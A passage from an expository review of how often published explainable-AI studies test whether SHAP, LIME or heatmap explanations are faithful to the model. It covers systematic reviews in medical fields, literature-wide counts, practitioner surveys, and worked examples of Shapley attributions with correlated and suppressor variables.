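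Salih and colleagues do not count faithfulness tests separately, but they describe each measure in a line or two. Judging by those descriptions, six of the 27 clearly test whether an explanation reflects the model. For example, Wall and colleagues shuffled the values of features that SHAP had ranked highly and checked whether the model's performance dropped, and Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked features for the same purpose. Three more measures might qualify on a generous reading. Under the strict rule, 204 to 207 of the 213 papers, or 96 to 97 percent, therefore count as untested.

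### Cancer and dental imaging: who looked at the heatmap?

Cancer imaging looks better than cardiology under the middle rule. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 papers from 2017 to 2024 and found no validation of the explanations in 178. Of the 193 papers with some validation, 104 had experts or users assess the explanations, 74 combined two or more validation methods, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 checked the explanations against clinical or biological knowledge. These groups overlap slightly, so they add up to more than 193.

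Dropping the papers that relied on clinical knowledge raises the untested share in cancer imaging from 48 percent to about 50 percent. Most of the quantitative metrics measured the model's predictions, but also dropping all ten papers that used such metrics raises the share only to about 53 percent. The increase is much smaller than in cardiology and intrusion detection because so many cancer imaging papers brought in doctors or other users.

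In interviews, surveys and usability tests, those people mostly judged whether an explanation looked reasonable or fitted their own diagnostic thinking. Fotopoulos and colleagues say that few studies systematically examined whether the explanations agreed with established knowledge, and even fewer used what they learned to change the model. They also counted some papers whose authors had not presented the exercise as validation. This is defensible, because a test can be useful whatever it is called, but another team might not have counted some of these papers. The reviewers developed the validation categories while reading, and a colleague checked a random sample of ten papers from each batch.

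The review does not report how many papers tested faithfulness. At most 84 papers used quantitative metrics or mixed methods, and only these could plausibly include such a test, so at least 77 percent of the papers fail the strict rule. The true share is probably much higher, because Fotopoulos and colleagues say few studies used formal metrics designed for explanations.

Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026, with two people extracting the data independently. Fifty-six studies included at least a broad check that the explanation highlighted a sensible part of the anatomy, so 8 percent fail the loose rule. Most of these checks were qualitative. Six studies made a formal comparison, for example by measuring how much the highlighted area overlapped an outlined lesion. None of the 61 studies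 tested faithfulness, so 100 percent fail the strict rule.

The middle rule gives a range for dentistry. Al-Hammad and colleagues list 31 studies whose main form of evaluation was an expert's review, a numerical measure, a test in which the researchers removed something, or a survey or usability test. They separately record that clinicians reviewed the explanations in 28 studies. These presumably include the 12 that relied mainly on an expert's review, but the other 16 may or may not be among the 31. Depending on the overlap, 14 to 30 studies (23 to 49 percent) had neither a listed form of evaluation nor a clinician's review.

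Inspecting heatmaps is appealing in dentistry because the image contains something specific to look for. If a model detects decay but the heatmap highlights an empty corner of the X-ray, something is wrong, but inspection can't show whether the model used the corner or the heatmap is inaccurate and the model used the tooth. Even when the heatmap highlights the decayed tooth, the model may have relied on something else, such as a marker left by the X-ray equipment, as Al-Hammad and colleagues warn.

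The person inspecting a heatmap usually knows the right answer and wants the model to work. Without a threshold fixed in advance, they can count a highlighted area that covers half the tooth and part of the jaw as a success. Researchers also choose which examples to print. Measuring the heatmap's overlap with an outlined lesion removes some of this freedom, but it still compares the heatmap with a person's idea of where the evidence should be.

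### Two very different figures for ultrasound

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, coded 387 original studies indexed up to July 2026 and identified an evaluation of the explanations in only 17 (4.4 percent). Ten of these used experts or other readers, four numerically tested faithfulness, stability or a similar property, and three examined clinical usefulness. In another 280 studies, the researchers reported or displayed an explanation, but the reviewers could identify no evaluation of it. In the remaining 90, the reviewers found neither a distinct explanation nor an evaluation of one.

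Fotopoulos and colleagues, in contrast, report that 72.2 percent of ultrasound studies in cancer imaging validated their explanations, and 61.1 percent did so with experts. Breast and thyroid applications account for 164 of the 387 studies that Shi and colleagues coded, so the two reviews partly cover the same kind of research, and the difference between 4 percent and 72 percent needs an explanation.

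Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers read the papers. Shi and colleagues worked mainly from titles, abstracts, keywords and other database fields, and consulted the full text only when these were not enough to classify a study. They say that their categories do not prove that the full paper lacks an evaluation. Fotopoulos and colleagues read the full texts. An abstract has room for the model's accuracy and perhaps the name of the explanation tool, but a sentence about two radiologists who looked over the heatmaps may appear only in the methods section.

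The 72.2 percent is doubtful as well. Neither it nor the 61.1 percent corresponds to a whole number of the 63 ultrasound papers in the cancer review. The two figures would fit 13 and 11 papers out of 18, for example, so they may come from a small subset. If so, reclassifying only a few papers would change the result a good deal.

For Shi and colleagues' sample, then, 96 percent is an upper limit on the share that fails the middle rule. They did not record whether authors commented on their explanations, so the loose rule cannot be applied. Under the strict rule, at least 99 percent fail on the evidence the reviewers saw, since no more than four studies had a numerical test. The problem with abstracts matters less for one comparison in the review, because it affects both counts. Shi and colleagues identified 62 studies that tested the model's predictions on data from an outside source, more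 than three times as many as evaluated the explanations in any way.

Ultrasound gives another reason not to rely on a quick look at one heatmap. The image depends on how the operator holds the probe and on the machine's settings, and Shi and colleagues warn that a heatmap that looks anatomically reasonable on one stored frame may change on the next. Authors who print only one frame would miss this change.

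### Small samples and unclear denominators

*A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 2,077 records to 13 studies, published from 2021 to 2025. The models in these studies look for signs of dementia in features such as long pauses or a shrinking vocabulary. Five studies formally evaluated their explanations on technical measures. Three measured whether the explanations stayed the same when the model was trained on different parts of the data, and found correlations between 0.65 and 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. One tested faithfulness. Experts reviewed the explanations in three studies.

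The count is unsettled even for 13 papers. Elsewhere in the same review, Shankar and colleagues report that only four studies formally assessed quality, usefulness or user satisfaction. They also list four studies that removed features to validate the explanations, in addition to the one they classify as testing faithfulness. Removing features resembles the cardiology tests that qualify under the strict rule. If it counts here too, eight or nine of the 13 studies fail that rule (62 to 69 percent). If only the test classified as a faithfulness test counts, 12 fail (92 percent).

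The speech studies also show how agreement between papers can exaggerate the evidence. Shankar and colleagues are encouraged that different studies and explanation methods pick out the same speech markers, and note that these markers fit what clinicians know about dementia. Yet six of the 13 studies used data from one public challenge, and most of those six analysed the same 156 people. Researchers who later compare their own SHAP chart with these publications might think they have several independent confirmations when they have closer to one. In another of the 13 studies, Ntampakis and colleagues built a system that retrieves published research to compose its explanations. Agreement with the literature is partly built into such a system, so it can hardly count as a test of it.

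In *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) cite a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 cancer studies covering diagnosis, prognosis and treatment planning. Barki and colleagues report that 87 percent of these studies lacked rigorous assessment of their explanations and 83 percent excluded clinicians, but they do not say what the review accepted as rigorous. The reviewers could have used something like the middle rule or a stricter one, so the 87 percent cannot be compared with the 48 percent in cancer imaging, where an informal expert opinion was enough.

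Reviewers' choice of which papers to include can also change the result. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, analysed 62 studies of systems that help doctors make decisions. Their inclusion criteria mention evaluation of interpretability, transparency, usability or trust. They then scored each study on a ten-point checklist and excluded those that scored below five. Studies earned one point for testing how faithful the explanations were and another for involving clinicians or other users. This is a sensible way to select better studies, but it should make testing look more common than it is in ordinary papers. Abbas and colleagues still complain of an absence of research on fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings.

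*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* has the opposite difficulty, because it did not select papers for explanations. It covers 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in similar settings, and 15 of them never mention explainability. Three used explanations only while developing the model, and two showed explanations to clinical staff. None tested whether the staff understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them. The relevant sample is the five studies that used explanations, so it would be misleading to say that 20 out of 20 failed to test them.

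### The same papers under three rules

The table shows the percentage of papers in each field that fail each rule. Where a review does not give the exact count, the table shows the range or limit that the review's figures allow.

| Field | Review | Papers | Untested if any comment counts | Untested if only a measure or an outside expert counts | Untested if only a faithfulness test counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
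| Intrusion detection | Ogunseyi and colleagues | 129 | 5% | 96% | at least 96% |
| Cardiology | Salih and colleagues | 213 | 43% | 78% | 96–97% |
| Cancer imaging | Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 | 48% | 49–53% | at least 77% |
| Dental imaging | Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | 8% | 23–49% | 100% |
| Medical ultrasound | Shi and colleagues | 387 | not recorded | up to 96% | at least 99% (mainly from abstracts) |
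| Speech and cognitive decline | Shankar and colleagues | 13 | not recorded | up to 62% | 62–92% |

The figures in the loose column are the least comparable. For cardiology and cancer imaging, they are the reviewers' own counts of papers with no evaluation, which may include papers with a passing comment about a chart. Ogunseyi and colleagues gave papers credit for such comments. Intrusion detection therefore looks about eight times better than cardiology in this column and worse in the next.

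The middle column probably reflects some real differences between fields. Medical researchers often work in or near a hospital and can ask a colleague to look at a heatmap, while the intrusion-detection studies relied heavily on public benchmarks and never involved an analyst in a controlled evaluation. But a single cardiologist's opinion counts the same as a careful numerical experiment in this column. A low figure means that somebody other than the authors, or some calculation, could have revealed a problem with the explanations, but not that the explanations were faithful.

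Under the strict rule, the fields look much more alike. Apart from the 13 speech studies, the untested share is at least 77 percent in every field, and it is 96 percent or more in four of the five larger samples. Even these shares may be too low, because some of the qualifying tests are weak. The strict rule can also be too harsh. A team that offers its heatmap only as a prompt for a radiologist to look again has more reason to test whether it helps the radiologist than whether it is faithful, and the rule gives no credit for testing helpfulness. This objection applies to few papers, however. Shi and colleagues found three ultrasound studies that examined clinical usefulness, and Al-Hammad and colleagues found three dental studies that assessed usability.

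All but one of these reviews concern medicine. The exception, on intrusion detection, shows that the problem extends beyond medicine, but it cannot establish what is normal in finance, remote sensing, engineering or software. Wang and colleagues' study of business papers does not fill the gap, because they recorded what authors claimed from SHAP and LIME, not whether those authors had tested the explanations.

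### Little sign of improvement over time

The reviews cannot show a trend over time because they cover different fields and use different counting rules. In the loose column, the untested share is 43 percent in cardiology papers found by 2023, 5 percent in intrusion-detection papers up to 2025 and 8 percent in dental papers up to 2026. Those figures alone could look like rapid progress, but the share for intrusion detection is 96 percent in the middle column.

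Evidence of a trend would have to come from within one review, and the reviewers mostly pool their years. Fotopoulos and colleagues compare 2024 with the earlier period on some measures, but not on validation of the explanations. The share of papers that made code available rose from 15.8 to 19 percent, and the share that built the model into a decision-support system rose from 6.4 to 17 percent.

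Their sample suggests that untested explanations have persisted beyond the early years, since 200 of the 371 papers appeared in 2024. Ultrasound research is newer still. In the broader set of papers from which Shi and colleagues drew their sample, the number rose from 50 in 2024 to 157 in 2025. The pooled results in both reviews therefore describe mostly recent work.

Al-Hammad and colleagues list a year and a main type of evaluation for every dental study, so earlier and later studies can be roughly compared. Of the 26 studies dated 2022 to 2024, 11 relied mainly on a numerical measure or a formal comparison with a marked region, compared with only 3 of the 35 dated 2025 or 2026. The share relying mainly on qualitative inspection rose from 10 of 26 to 17 of 35, and the share relying mainly on experts rose from 4 of 26 to 8 of 35. The numbers are small, and a study listed under one type may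 have used others as well, but these counts are not evidence that the field is moving towards firmer tests as it grows.

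## Counts across the whole literature and surveys of practitioners

Counts of the whole literature cover far more than medicine, but they include too many papers to read closely, so researchers rely on keywords or a language model.

### Fewer than one paper in a hundred

The largest count is in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Ashley Suh and three colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They spent three months refining a Scopus search with a professional librarian, and found 18,254 papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. A narrower search for signs that people had tested the explanations left 253. Three people scored each of these papers and judged 16 to be off topic. Of the rest, 128 contained some form of study with people, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

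The other 109 papers matched the search but contained no such study. Some argued that a model explainable by design needed no test, and others only compared their explanations with labels that people had written earlier.

The 0.7 percent is a lower bound because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. They read only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "human" or "user" followed closely by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The terms had to appear in that order, and "study" was not among them. An abstract that mentions a "user evaluation" would therefore pass, but not one that says "a user study with 40 doctors", "we evaluated the charts with users" or "thirteen cardiologists assessed the charts". The search also missed any study described only in the body of a paper. Shi and colleagues' ultrasound review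 could miss such studies too, because it relied mainly on abstracts.

If 5 percent of the unread papers contained a study with people, the total would rise from 128 to about 1,030, or 5.6 percent. A total that size is plausible. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 user studies in health care alone. Their search had turned up 1,346 papers from all fields that looked like user studies from their titles and abstracts. But for most of the literature to count as tested with people, about half of the unread papers would need to contain such a study. Suh and colleagues similarly note that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7 percent.

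Some of the 18,254 papers also hardly need a study with people. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover how a physical system works and can check the discovery directly. They think such papers are a small minority but did not count them.

A study with people can also be a poor test. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many used students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some researchers only asked participants whether the method was explainable, and others had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

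The count covers only tests with people, so a paper that measured faithfulness only by computer falls among the 99.3 percent. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many explanations went entirely untested.

### What authors of new methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues counted both kinds of test in a much smaller set, 617 papers on explainability from six recent meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 56 percent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11 percent to include a user study.

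The 11 percent figure is further evidence that 0.7 percent is too low. It amounts to about 65 papers from three conferences over roughly two years, half as many as Suh and colleagues found in every field over a decade.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the model's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, each about one paper, and agreed with the model on 22 (88 percent). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 percent. The check was spread across all 20 questions, so the one about faithfulness probably came up only once or twice. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered yes for 11 percent of papers, it would report user studies in 11 percent even if none had one. An error rate that high is unlikely for this question, because a user study is easy to recognise, but 25 answers are too few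 to rule it out.

The 56 percent figure is also limited because the model recorded what authors claimed without judging the quality of their tests, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Only about a quarter of the sampled papers were primarily about post-hoc explanations of black-box models, such as those produced by SHAP, while half were primarily about models that were interpretable by design. The published figures do not show how often the post-hoc papers tested faithfulness.

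*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), an older review done by hand, found similar results. It covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that looked reasonable. Another 58 percent used some numerical evaluation, and 22 percent ran a user study, with some papers doing both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field of application, so only about 5 percent of the 312 papers tested their explanations with such experts.

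Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties that a good explanation might have, and most of the papers with a numerical evaluation measured just one or two. The two most common were coherence, which means agreement with what people already believe, and how well the explanation reproduces the model's output. Correctness, their word for faithfulness, was measured less often than either. The 58 percent therefore includes papers that measured coherence but not faithfulness.

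Testing of new methods became somewhat more common during those years. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with numerical evaluation rose slightly, while user studies stayed at around 20 percent. Nauta and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 190 studies published from 1990 to 2017, of which only 21 percent had any evaluation beyond toy examples. They warn that their own higher figures may partly reflect the conferences they chose.

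### Why method papers test more, and why the figures do not average

A paper that proposes a new explanation method has to show that the method works, because the method is its contribution. Reviewers will also want to know whether it beats existing methods, and 74 percent of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample claimed to make that comparison. The invented hospital team, by contrast, contributes a prediction of heart disease, which it can support with accuracy figures. Testing the SHAP charts would take extra work and could only confirm what readers already assume or force the team to remove a figure.

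The same difference appears within the 2023 scoping review, where papers that introduced a new explanation method evaluated their explanations more than twice as often as the rest. Nauta and colleagues excluded 49 papers from their statistics because these only applied or evaluated existing methods and would have distorted the results on how authors test new ones. Their results therefore can't show what happens when other researchers adopt a method.

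| Who counted | Which papers | What counted as a test | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainali and Weber | 187 application papers that referenced SHAP or LIME | Any experiment on the explanations | 19% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers of every kind | A study with people, signalled in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers, 77% of them proposing new methods | A claimed faithfulness test | 56% |
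| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same 617 papers | A claimed user study | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method | A numerical evaluation | 58% |
| Nauta and colleagues | The same 312 papers | A user study | 22% |

Averaging these figures with Mainali and Weber's 81 percent untested would produce a number that describes no group of papers. Pooling Mainali and Weber's 187 papers with Suh and colleagues' 18,254 would be no better, because the resulting tested share of 0.9 percent comes almost entirely from a keyword search for studies with people. The 81 percent is the relevant figure for someone reading an application paper with a SHAP chart, despite its small sample. The higher rates of testing among method papers matter to that reader only if a test result on one model and dataset also holds for another.

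### When two methods disagree

Researchers who don't test an explanation could at least compare it with one from a second tool, as many practitioners do, though the two often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial for which the first explanation listed a past bankruptcy as a factor in favour of denial and the second listed it as a factor against denial.

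The interviewees did not care much whether the scores themselves matched, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They looked at which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of inputs that appear in the top $k$ of both explanations:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

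Rank agreement counts an input only if it also has the same position in both lists. Suppose the top five inputs for a patient, in order, are age, smoking, cholesterol, blood pressure and exercise according to SHAP, and age, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and weight according to LIME. The lists share three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.6. Only age has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.2.

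Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They applied them to models trained on criminal-justice records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For methods that depend on random samples or a number of steps, they used either enough for the results to settle or far more than earlier work had recommended. Too little sampling is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreements.

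On the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The relatively high feature agreement means little because the data have only seven inputs. Any two lists of five must share at least three, and lists drawn at random would score 0.71 on average. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which have 20 inputs.

For the news articles, the comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, so the two lists usually had the same word in the same position at most once. Random orderings would score about 0.02.

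On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, showed essentially no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanations can disagree without either misdescribing the model, because some methods, such as gradients and SHAP values, measure different things. But when a paper prints one chart and calls the longest bars "the most important factors", readers can't tell that another popular tool might have ranked different factors highest.

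Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and engineers five pairs of charts each, all explaining the same model's predictions on the criminal-justice data. Participants judged 68 percent of the pairs to be mostly or completely in disagreement. When SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it two thirds of the time. They gave three main reasons for their choices, none of which involved testing the explanation against the model: the theory behind a method or its publication date (33 percent), a better match with intuition (32 percent), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23 percent).

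The paper's best-known figure is that 86 percent either used arbitrary rules of thumb to settle disagreements or did not know how to settle them. The percentage covers only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

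### How practitioners check an explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked more directly about testing. The 34 people in their survey had used post-hoc explanations, and each described a recent project. Most questions allowed more than one answer.

| Answer | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Why they chose the method* | | |
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
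| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |
| *How they evaluated whether the explanations were correct* | | |
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a clear numerical measure | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not evaluate, but expected them to be correct | 5 | 14.7% |
| Did not evaluate, and was unsure | 3 | 8.8% |

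The last two rows make up the 23.5 percent who either assumed faithfulness or did not evaluate it. The five who expected their explanations to be correct said this was because the explanations matched their expectations. In effect, they treated a plausibility check as enough.

Untested explanations look much rarer in this survey than in published application papers, but most of the difference could come from the counting rule. The survey counts a comparison with expert knowledge as an evaluation, as does the loose rule in reviews of single fields. At most 16 of the 34 people used a numerical measure or a user study, so at least 18 (53 percent) used a weaker check or none.

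Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1 percent) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. At least seven people must therefore have given both answers. They may have been right that the explanations helped, since an explanation can lead an engineer to a real bug, which the engineer can then confirm directly. But a false explanation that matches what a user already believes can also feel helpful, and the survey can't distinguish the two cases.

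Earlier research gives some reason to doubt such reports. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, including SHAP. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary, the data scientists did not understand the tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study as a warning that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

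In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) followed this with a preregistered controlled experiment on 119 practitioners. Participants with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17 percent less accurate about the data and the model. Kaur and her co-authors attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If they are right, a neat chart may discourage people from checking it as carefully as they should.

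Companies had similar habits several years ago. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Roughly 30 of those people worked where explanations were already in use. Feature attributions were by far the most popular kind of explanation, and were mostly used by the engineers who had built the model. Organisations generally treated the judgement of experts in the field as the right answer, and many considered an explanation successful if it came close to the expert's intuition. This is a measure of plausibility, though an absurd chart can still prompt an engineer to investigate.

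Bhatt and colleagues also list the criteria used to judge explanations in eight deployed systems. Only one system used faithfulness. Three, in lending, insurance and content moderation, used completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the model's output. Exact SHAP values satisfy this requirement by construction, so meeting it doesn't show whether SHAP divided the output sensibly among the inputs.

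### The reasons people give for not testing

Of the reasons for leaving explanations untested, not knowing how to test them has the most direct support. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explanations for language software. Eleven said that current methods did not meet their needs. Some pointed to the lack of agreed measures, and others to the lack of benchmarks for comparing explanations from different methods. They also wanted datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer, but such data are often unavailable or expensive to produce.

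Those datasets would test only plausibility, because they record why a person would give an answer, not how the model produced its answer. The interviewees named faithfulness as a main requirement of a useful explanation, but the benchmark they asked for would not measure it.

Cost is the usual objection to tests with people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) describe such tests as expensive, hard to scale and hard to reproduce, but say that the numerical substitutes give almost no information about whether an explanation is useful. They tried using AI models that read both text and images as stand-ins for human participants and found encouraging agreement, but expect these models to complement tests with people, not replace them. Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping computed tests. For example, a team can remove the top-ranked inputs and check whether the output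 changes. This test needs no participants, and a team that has already trained a model and run SHAP usually has the resources for it.

Explanations are sometimes meant to reassure people. One data scientist told Dhaini and colleagues that the aim was to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Bhatt and colleagues heard that executives promoted explainability as part of their organisation's AI principles and that it sometimes became "a checkbox". A chart can serve either purpose without being correct, and failing a test would make it harder to use for either. However, only 3 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust.

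Clear instructions and ready-made software would help the 15 people who did not know how to check their explanations. They would do less for the five who saw no need because the charts matched their expectations, or for a company that wants a chart mainly to calm its clients. Both would probably check only if a journal, a customer or a regulator asked them to.

### Who answers these surveys

All the surveys that ask about testing in any detail are small. Even if the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues were a random sample, the true share who skip checking faithfulness or assume it could be anywhere from about 12 to 40 percent. They were volunteers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Dhaini and colleagues invited 94 experts, and 14 expressed interest. They recruited the last of their 15 participants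 through a referral.

People who volunteer to discuss explainability probably know and care more about it than the average author of an application paper. If so, the surveys understate how often people skip testing explanations. They may also overstate dissatisfaction, since specialists know the tools' faults. A clinician who runs SHAP once for a paper might report no difficulty because they never realized the chart needed checking.

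Clinicians are largely missing from the samples. Of the 34 respondents, 71 percent worked in academia. About two thirds of those who named a research area were in computer science or a related field, and only about 10 percent were in health care. Krishna and colleagues interviewed people in technology and finance. None of the surveys was aimed at the researchers who wrote the application papers that reviewers had found to lack a test of their explanations, so those researchers may have had different reasons from the ones practitioners give.

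Larger recent surveys cover other topics. Business Today's *Most Data Leaders Cannot Fully Trace AI Decisions, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a Harris Poll of 812 senior data managers in eight countries. Just over half had delayed or blocked the use of AI agents because of concerns about explainability, and only 19 percent always required an agent to "show its work" before approving it. 80 percent considered an accurate decision that nobody could explain riskier than a wrong one that came with an explanation. The reported results concern whether an explanation exists, not whether anyone checked it. The interviews for *ExCritique* (2026) covered how people judge explanations, but had only nine participants, and the explanations were texts written by language models. The 197 people surveyed for *Interpreting Interpretability* are still the largest of these samples asked about a tool like SHAP,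 and their answers are more than six years old.

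## Mathematical results on what feature attributions can show

Researchers who leave a SHAP chart untested have one serious argument on their side: the chart may be correct by construction. Only one division of the output meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions, and for some models software can compute it exactly. In a linear model, each input $x_i$ has a coefficient $\beta_i$ and an average value $\mu_i$, and its attribution in the most common version of SHAP is

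$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

This formula appears in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote. Testing the result might seem as pointless as testing an average if the software has applied the formula correctly.

The argument rules out sampling noise and arithmetic mistakes. But the proof is about a game whose payoff is the expected output when only some inputs are known, and that payoff can be calculated in more than one way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that the axioms hold for the game but not always for the model. One axiom gives zero to any player who never changes the payoff, yet an input that the model ignores can still change the payoff under some of these calculations.

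### Two identical inputs

Suppose two inputs in a dataset are always equal and average 0. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 4, the output is 4, and SHAP has to divide that 4 between the two inputs.

How Shapley values divide credit between the inputs depends on the model's expected output when only the second input is known. Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing first input with values from the whole dataset, which average 0. Conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the known second input, and the first input is 4 in all of them.

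| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 4 | 4 |
| Second only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In the marginal version, the first input always adds 4 and the second adds nothing, so the attributions are 4 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever input is included first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are 2 and 2. Both results are exact and satisfy the axioms for their own game.

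Chen and colleagues produced the same effect with real health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Conditional values still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it is correlated with the model's inputs. Such attributions can help reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute such as race, but it would be wrong to conclude that this model used body mass index.

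Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. A paper can therefore cite their definition but report values computed from marginal expectations.

### An input that only removes noise

Now suppose the target is a signal $s$. One sensor records $s + d$, where $d$ is interference, and a second sensor records only $d$. The signal and the interference are independent, and both average 0. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, which gives exactly $s$.

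At $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the marginal attributions are 3 and −2. Yet the second input alone carries no information about the target. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

If the interference is −3 and the signal is still 1, the inputs are −2 and −3, and their attributions are −2 and 3. The input unrelated to the target now has the larger attribution, and the only input that contains the signal appears to lower the prediction.

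Conditional values still give the suppressor some credit, because it becomes informative once the first input is known. If $s$ and $d$ follow the same normal distribution, someone who knows only that the first input is 3 should guess that half of it is signal, or 1.5. Learning that the interference is 2 lowers the estimate to 1. Averaging over both orders of learning the inputs gives attributions of 1.25 for the first input and −0.25 for the suppressor.

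Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the formulas for a more general version of this problem. They found that both versions of SHAP, LIME, plain gradients and several other methods give a suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a plausible medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to work out how unusual a patient's reading is. A SHAP chart would then include a bar for age. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the sound model, and another might conclude that growing older protects against the disease.

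Images can contain suppressors too. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a model may use the pixels of a watermark to subtract it from the picture underneath. Attributions alone do not show whether the model is doing this or using the watermark as a shortcut to guess the answer, and trying to correct a model that is only subtracting the watermark could make it less accurate.

An interpretable model does not solve this problem either. The coefficient of −1 in the sensor example is easy to read, but interpreting it correctly requires knowing how the two inputs are related.

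### True to the model or true to the data

The −2 in the sensor example correctly describes the model, which subtracts the second input. It misleads only readers who take it as evidence about the target. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction when they ask whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first aim with a bank that must explain a refused loan. The applicant wants to know about this model, so an input the model ignores should get no credit. They trained a model on real loans and set each applicant's inputs to their average values one at a time, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when inputs were ranked by marginal SHAP values than by conditional ones. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal values measure how much the output changes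 when an input is set to its average.

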